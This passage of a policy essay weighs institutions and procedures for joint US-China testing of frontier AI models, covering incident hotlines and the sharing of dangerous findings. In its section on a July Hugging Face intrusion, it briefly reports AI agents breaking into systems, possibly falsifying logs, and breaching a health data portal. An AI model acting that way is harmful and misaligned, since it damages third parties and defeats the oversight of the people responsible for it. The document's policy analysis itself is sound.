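China has also started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and which has since launched in Shanghai. Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on the supply chains behind AI. Whether or not they are right, an American official would find it very hard to defend sending an unreleased model to WAICO.

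WAICO could borrow testers from Shanghai AI Lab, but then the United States might as well work with the lab directly. WAICO may be more useful for bringing developing countries into discussions of test standards, as long as its own standards don't compete with the network's.

The United Nations has the opposite problem, because almost every country belongs to it. The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to gather evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all governments. Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at September's General Assembly mentioned AI, according to an internal UN count that Regroup Playbook cites. More than 30 countries backed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for human control of AI and asked governments to explore whether they need a new institution.

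On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, and the next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes what seems to be an emerging division of labour, in which the UN provides a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments enforce the rules and independent evaluators check compliance. Under that arrangement, someone other than the UN would have to do the testing, even if the framework succeeded.

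It would also need American support, but Trump has rejected "globalist regulation" of AI. According to the German Marshall Fund, he has also written on his social network that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that his own leadership and regulatory powers gave enough protection. He objects to outside control, so his objection applies fully to a UN inspectorate but much less to an office that compares test results and can't give orders.

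### An agency modelled on the IAEA

Several people have proposed new institutions because the existing ones are inadequate. The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear material, sends inspectors to check them and helps countries use nuclear energy peacefully. OpenAI's leaders have suggested a similar authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely a model is used.

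Belfield proposes a more gradual version of the idea, an International AI Agency that would write common standards and check that countries follow them. He argues that governments won't want to enforce costly safety rules if other countries undercut them. Like the IAEA, the agency would also share the technology's benefits, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

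Testing would begin in the national institutes, which would evaluate new models separately, compare results and agree on the best procedure for each danger as the standard. The agency would start by checking companies' published promises against the institutes' findings. Later it could monitor computing remotely, using methods that don't reveal what a company is working on. Inspectors would come last, perhaps checking randomly chosen chips for tampering and eventually running evaluations inside data centres. The institutes have already taken some of the early steps by testing frontier models and running joint exercises.

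Regroup Playbook makes the strongest technical objection. It argues that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for software, which people can easily copy, alter and send across a border. Belfield replies that training a model depends heavily on physical infrastructure. He expects the largest training runs by 2030 to use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4 did. Inspectors could find a site with the tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of power that such a run would need.

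This is a good reply if the agency's job is to find hidden training. It helps much less with testing the finished model, which fits on a rack of disks. The agency would know that a country had trained a large model but would still need permission to examine it.

Belfield doubts that China would join the agency at the start. He cites hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at American chip controls, and fear of Chinese spying. He therefore expects a body made up of American allies, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which members would sell large numbers of advanced chips only to countries that met the agency's standards. China could earn access to these chips by accepting monitoring.

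That incentive looks weaker than it did in 2024. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can now get under licence. According to TechRadar, Bessent said in November that they had ordered few because China was building its own supply, though he thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind. If Beijing would still rather wait for domestic chips than buy the H200, it may not accept foreign inspectors in exchange for a slightly better chip.

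Judging by the IAEA's history, an international AI agency is unlikely to produce quick results. The IAEA opened in 1957 with limited safeguards, and its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s. If an AI agency took as long, developers would release several generations of frontier models before the agency agreed on how to inspect them.

### Standards without inspectors

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026 that governments could have a less ambitious body within months. His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The Group of Seven (G7) created it in 1989 without a treaty, through a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether countries have adequate laws and regulators, but does not inspect banks itself. Banks avoid countries on its blacklist,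 which makes the list very effective. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

Trager's AI body would similarly assess governments. Its standards could ban models that pose severe biological risks and require companies to accept third-party safety evaluations. Officials could check most of this by reading each country's laws. Members could refuse to buy AI from countries that fell short, or refuse to sell them chips and chipmaking machines. Cloud companies would report suspicious computing, much as banks report suspicious payments.

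He wants the United States and China to have permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, according to a summary by the Bulgarian news site Actualno. The two countries together have more than four-fifths of the world's computing power for AI. But he would start without them if necessary, because he thinks their companies would follow the rules to keep their customers and suppliers in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf.

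A country can have an excellent testing law but poor testers. The body Trager proposes would know that China required an independent evaluation, but not whether the evaluators had brought out the model's full ability. Requiring consensus is also a problem, because either Washington or Beijing could presumably block a bad rating of itself. Trager accepts that the body couldn't stop secret state programmes without tracking chips and inspecting sites. He sees the body as preparation for stricter arrangements.

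Regroup Playbook presents civil aviation as the better example. When governments met in Chicago in 1944, Britain and the United States fought over routes and fares and never really settled the dispute, but the conference's technical committees agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, said, "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather." The International Civil Aviation Organization still sets common standards, which national regulators enforce, while countries bargain separately over landing rights.

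For AI, the aviation approach would mean agreeing on test methods in one forum and leaving chips and access to models for another. This is a sensible way to keep a dispute over exports from ending the technical work. But a cross-border test needs access to models more than anything else, and this approach leaves that access to be negotiated later.

### An allied project that deals with rivals later

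Belfield also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving training to large technology companies or to one state. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase investment if it worked and then merge the remaining projects into the partnership. Agreements with adversaries would come in the fifth and last phase.

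The partners would test their own models in a few heavily guarded facilities. That might eventually make cross-border testing simpler, because China would negotiate with one organisation instead of several competing companies. China would also know where the most capable Western models were.

But China would spend the first four phases watching its rivals combine their money, chips and talent. It would have strong reason to build a matching project in secret, and by the fifth phase there might be two closed programmes with little contact between them. Beijing would still face the kind of exclusive group it objects to, even if, as Belfield would presumably reply, an allied project is less threatening than a purely American one. The partnership would start hosting American-Chinese tests far too late.

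### A joint American-Chinese laboratory

The most radical proposal is for the two countries to build the model together. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Lawfare, 2025), Goldstein and Salib argue that the race is dangerous because, if AI will decide who is militarily dominant, the country that is behind may be tempted to attack before it is too late. They also argue that disarmament won't work, because the same models that help an army also cure diseases and create wealth.

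Unlike missiles, AI models cost almost nothing to copy. The leading country could end the race by giving its rival a copy of its model, but the rival couldn't know whether the leader had kept a better one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want a joint laboratory that is the best in the world, so that both countries know they have the best model.

One hypothetical arrangement is a merger of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. The merged laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power used to run them roughly equally.

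Such a laboratory would remove much of the access problem, because American and Chinese staff would both have the weights and the training records and could run any test they liked before either version was released. They would still have to test the two versions separately, since even a little further training can change how a model behaves.

The strongest objection to OpenSeek, and the one the proposal was meant to answer, is that a country could use what its researchers learned there in a better, secret laboratory. Goldstein and Salib reply that a secret rival would struggle to beat the joint laboratory, which would have the top researchers and the largest stock of computing power. That is true only if both governments send their best people and most of their chips. Each would need a way to check that the other had done so, which brings back the problem of inspecting hidden projects.

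The idea has also become less politically feasible since April 2025. Goldstein and Salib see the leaking of ideas between American and Chinese colleagues as a benefit, but after September's distillation accusations, the US government is unwilling to merge OpenAI with DeepSeek.

### Whether a new body would solve the access problem

Apart from the joint laboratory, none of the new institutions would change who controls access to models. The developer has the model, and its government decides whether foreigners may see it. If an international inspector asks Anthropic for an unreleased model, Anthropic will want to know where the inspector comes from, who else will see the results and whether Washington approves. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab would face the same questions.

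A new body would also be a target for espionage. If it kept American model weights and Chinese test questions in one building, an intelligence service that gained access could steal both. Its staff would need security clearances from two governments that don't recognise each other's clearances.

A neutral tester could still make some refusals less likely. An American developer that would never accept a Chinese tester might accept a Singaporean or Swiss one, and so might a Chinese developer that would refuse an American tester. Both governments would have to trust the tester's report, and the tester would need enough skill to deserve that trust. Regular requests under a standing agreement would also cause less political trouble than a special request for each model.

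A new body would reduce the access problem slightly but would still face most of it. Governments would make more difference by promising each other in advance which models they will open for testing, and to whom. They could do that through the existing dialogue.

### A small secretariat without a treaty

A technical secretariat could do useful work without access to anyone's secrets. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues for starting with open-weight models. Researchers anywhere can inspect these models and check whether they meet a standard, so the two countries don't need blind trust or special shared infrastructure. Both governments also want open models to flourish, and a disaster involving an open model could turn the public against all of them.

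The secretariat might have a dozen people, some American, some Chinese and a few from the host country. They could:

- keep the final questions for joint tests and release them to both laboratories at the same time;
- maintain one copy of the test software and a record of every change;
- draw random samples, so that neither side chooses which answers people check;
- compare the two sets of scores and find out why they differ.

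At an assumed $250,000 a person, salaries would come to $3 million a year, less than a third of CAISI's budget.

The two governments could set up a joint office without a treaty. A paragraph in a leaders' declaration was enough to create the Financial Action Task Force, and two agencies could start with even less, such as an exchange of letters. Trump and Xi may soon have an opportunity, since The Straits Times reported that they were expected to meet again at the Group of Twenty (G20) summit in Miami in December. It would be hard to describe the office as globalist if it belonged to the two countries and didn't regulate anyone. China might prefer a link to the UN, but its support for the bilateral dialogue suggests that it wouldn't insist on one.

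Singapore would be a good location, if it agreed. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab would run the models in their own countries, so the secretariat would not need many chips and the American chip rules would hardly matter.

The secretariat should start testing soon, because the supply of suitable models may shrink. China's draft export rules would restrict the weights of its most capable models, and MacCarthy says that Beijing is moving towards keeping those models closed. The secretariat could continue testing older models, but the results would matter less each year.

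Without a treaty or a formal agreement with the host country, the secretariat would probably lack the legal immunity that international organisations usually have. A local court could order it to hand over its files, and its Chinese and American employees would still be subject to their own countries' secrecy laws. Until that changed, it should not keep hazardous biology questions, hacking tools or unreleased model weights on its premises.

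## Reporting results and acting on a dangerous finding

Suppose CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab find that an unreleased American model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The Chinese testers now have information that their country's intelligence service would want. If the testers tell Beijing, officials can warn Chinese companies to strengthen their defences. The officials can also tell Chinese developers that such a model is possible and roughly how good theirs must be to match it.

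### A test result as intelligence

In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as evidence of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen didn't claim that anyone had used them against China. He would learn much more from a joint test than from news about the models, including which kinds of target a model can break into and how often it succeeds. A low score would also be useful to him, because it would show where the other country is weak.

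The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on common tests but keeping the results private, an option described in the magazine article *MAD problem*. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University notes in the article that data used to monitor safety are hard to separate from information that helps AI development. Keeping results private would protect both kinds of information, but a government that found something alarming would have no duty to warn the other. The two sides need rules for sharing some findings without sharing all the underlying information.

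### What is known about the incident channel

The obvious route for a warning is the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September, but little about it is public. Lim and Kok reported that Bessent did not explain how it would work when he proposed it. In November, according to The Straits Times, he described it as a direct channel for serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

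It is still unclear which incidents would count, but experts who spoke to VOA suggested several triggers. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, expects one trigger to be an AI agent accessing websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, would look for serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research.

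Most of these triggers would miss a dangerous test result, because a model can show in a sealed test that it could shut down a hospital without any hospital closing or any agent escaping. Sisson's "unexpected behaviour" might cover such a result, but a tester shouldn't have to argue about definitions before sending a warning. The two governments would need to explicitly add test findings to the channel's triggers.

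The two governments would also need to hear about problems themselves. Triolo says each country must require its main AI companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on when to notify each other.

### Hotlines, and calls that nobody answered

War on the Rocks (2026) assesses the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to reduce the risk of misunderstanding. The channel has no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development.

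Such measures have still been useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the Americans used it to avoid miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election, though a hotline cannot make the recipient act on a warning.

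The American record with China is worse. Lim and Kok write that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In the 2023 balloon crisis, the Chinese military did not put the American call through, so a better phone line would not have helped.

Regular contact might help more. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea. They find that American-Chinese dialogues can last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some benefit. Political disputes can still interrupt them, as happened after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

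War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself, but also notes that a departure from agreed behaviour can give early warning. For example, if Beijing normally acknowledged alerts within six hours and then stopped, Washington could take the silence as a warning sign.

The channel looks better suited to accidents than to test results. After an accident, the country whose model caused it benefits from explaining quickly that it was not an attack. A country that reports a dangerous test result gives intelligence to its rival and may get nothing in return, so it will be tempted to stay silent.

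### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the kind of accident that the channel should handle. OpenAI admitted in a 26 August report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Foreign governments had reason to worry too. VOA reported that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

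China had its own interest in the incident, because Chinese developers distribute their models through Hugging Face, and agents that could falsify logs might also have been able to alter files. There is no public sign that Washington briefed Beijing. In September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) was still urging the United States to open the dialogue with a technical briefing on the incident and let the Chinese side ask questions.

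Beijing would probably have listened. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) reported that agents acting without oversight "would rank very high" among the Chinese government's concerns.

An agreed procedure would not have stopped the break-in, because stopping it depended on OpenAI noticing its own agents in time. It could have helped a Chinese company that found the same agents on its servers and suspected an American attack. A first message could have given the time the intrusion began, the network addresses the agents used and whether they were still running. A second could have listed files that users should check for tampering. Neither message would have revealed how the model worked. For either to be useful, OpenAI would have had to tell Washington quickly.

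### The cryptographic weaknesses

The case disclosed in December is harder because the danger was a discovery rather than an attack. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

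The US government learned of the weaknesses first, and the companies say they reported them promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. At least one other company also knew. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

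The NSA told the public on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Britain confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the discoverers on 5 December.

There is no public evidence that anyone told China privately. The joint statement mentions only the US government. *Chinese cybersecurity expert*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, relies on the public statement and argues that if a handful of foreign models can find and fix such flaws, the timing of a country's defence is "effectively set elsewhere".

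Britain's experience shows the value of early notice. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reported that British officials could tell the public not to worry about bank accounts, and that they judged their existing timetable for replacing the old cryptography, with a final deadline of 2035, to be still sufficient. Chinese officials would have found it harder to give such assurances if they had only the public warning.

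The US government had good reasons not to give China the full finding. With the name of the affected algorithm, Chinese codebreakers would know where to look, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. US intelligence agencies may also have wanted to use the weakness, though nothing public confirms this.

A much shorter notice would have had little downside. A few hours before the NSA's announcement, Washington could have told Beijing that the discovery was valid, that it affected algorithms in use, that it posed no immediate threat, and that the newer post-quantum standards were safe from it. All of this became public within days. Earlier notice would have increased the risk that the news would leak or that someone would trade on it.

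The last point in that notice was important because, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published a separate, theoretical attack on the cryptography meant to replace today's systems. The NSA gave little detail, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was referring to that research. Anyone who wrongly assumed it was might have delayed moving to the standards the NSA was recommending. A warning can omit the attack method, but it should identify the defences that still work.

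Beijing might also have asked for proof. A cryptography blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. China could also create a new key and challenge the Americans to break it, which would spare them from handing over the code, though China would still learn which algorithm was weak. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to confirm this way. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to check that it proves the right claim.

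Even a perfect procedure wouldn't have answered the complaint in Global Times, since Washington would still have known first and chosen the date.

### Deciding what counts as dangerous before the test

The Center for American Progress, a liberal US think tank, wants the two countries to define a "genuine security threat" in advance, starting with a narrow definition and expanding it later. The phrase comes from a post by China's state broadcaster that asked for a distinction between genuine threats and mere technological competition. Many people read the post as setting out Beijing's conditions for the September talks.

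It also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, and recommends that a working group find out what the proposal means.

A definition agreed before the test is harder for either side to reinterpret once it knows whose model has failed. The definition also needs to specify a response. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it would initially limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. The December discovery seems to have had no such agreed response. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their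 cryptography research, but that they appeared to be continuing their tests.

For an American-Chinese test, the rules could look like this. The deadlines are only examples.

| Finding | Who hears, and when | How much detail | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the danger threshold | Both governments, within 30 days | Scores, test set-up and limits | The testers publish a joint report |
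| Above it, in an unreleased model | The developer at once; both governments within 72 hours | Type and level of danger, but no prompts or answers | The developer delays release until new safeguards pass a retest |
| Above it, in a model with public weights | The developer at once; both governments within 24 hours | The same, plus defences that work | Both governments warn likely targets, since nobody can recall the weights |
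| A model has acted outside the test | The other government within hours, through the incident channel | Times, affected systems and whether the model is still running | The testers stop the model and keep the logs |

The developer hears first because it can act fastest. The other government should also have to acknowledge the message, keep it confidential until an agreed date and say whether it has seen the same problem in its own country's models.

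Washington could not by itself promise the delay in the second row, because its pre-release review is voluntary. The developer would have to sign the rules too. Both governments would also have to accept that the same finding leads to the same action, whether the model is Chinese or American. Otherwise, each would suspect the other of using safety to hold back a competitor.

### How reporting goes wrong

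The most likely failure is that one side will say nothing. The first signs would be slow acknowledgements, cancelled meetings or a government learning about an incident from the press. The two sides could send a routine test message every week, so that they would notice an unanswered one before a crisis. They could also name deputies and a second route, such as the embassies. The reporting deadline could run from when a developer first has good evidence, even if its investigation isn't finished.

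Signs of a leak might include test details in a newspaper or a model that suddenly does well on questions that should be secret. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The safest approach is to send less of it, so the testers could keep the dangerous answers in the country that produced them. They could also give each recipient a slightly different version of the report, so that investigators could trace a leaked copy.

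Propaganda is harder to prevent, because a government can mislead people with an accurate score. Warning signs include a press release that names the other country's model but leaves out the test set-up, or one that appears just before trade talks. The audience may also dismiss a sound warning as politics. In November, Britain's cyber agency reportedly said that China was highly likely to use AI often for hacking by 2028. China's foreign ministry accused Britain of politicising cybersecurity to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). The agency was forecasting a state's behaviour, but a test result could get the same reception. It would help to draft the report before the run and to include any disagreement between the two laboratories in it.

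A report that finds no danger can mislead people without anyone intending it. A warning sign is a company or minister calling a model "safe" without saying which version the testers examined or what they looked for. Because a test can miss a dangerous model, the report should open with a narrow claim, such as "We found no sign that this version can carry out the cyberattack we agreed to test for." The report should also have an expiry date, and it should lapse earlier if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or removes a safeguard.
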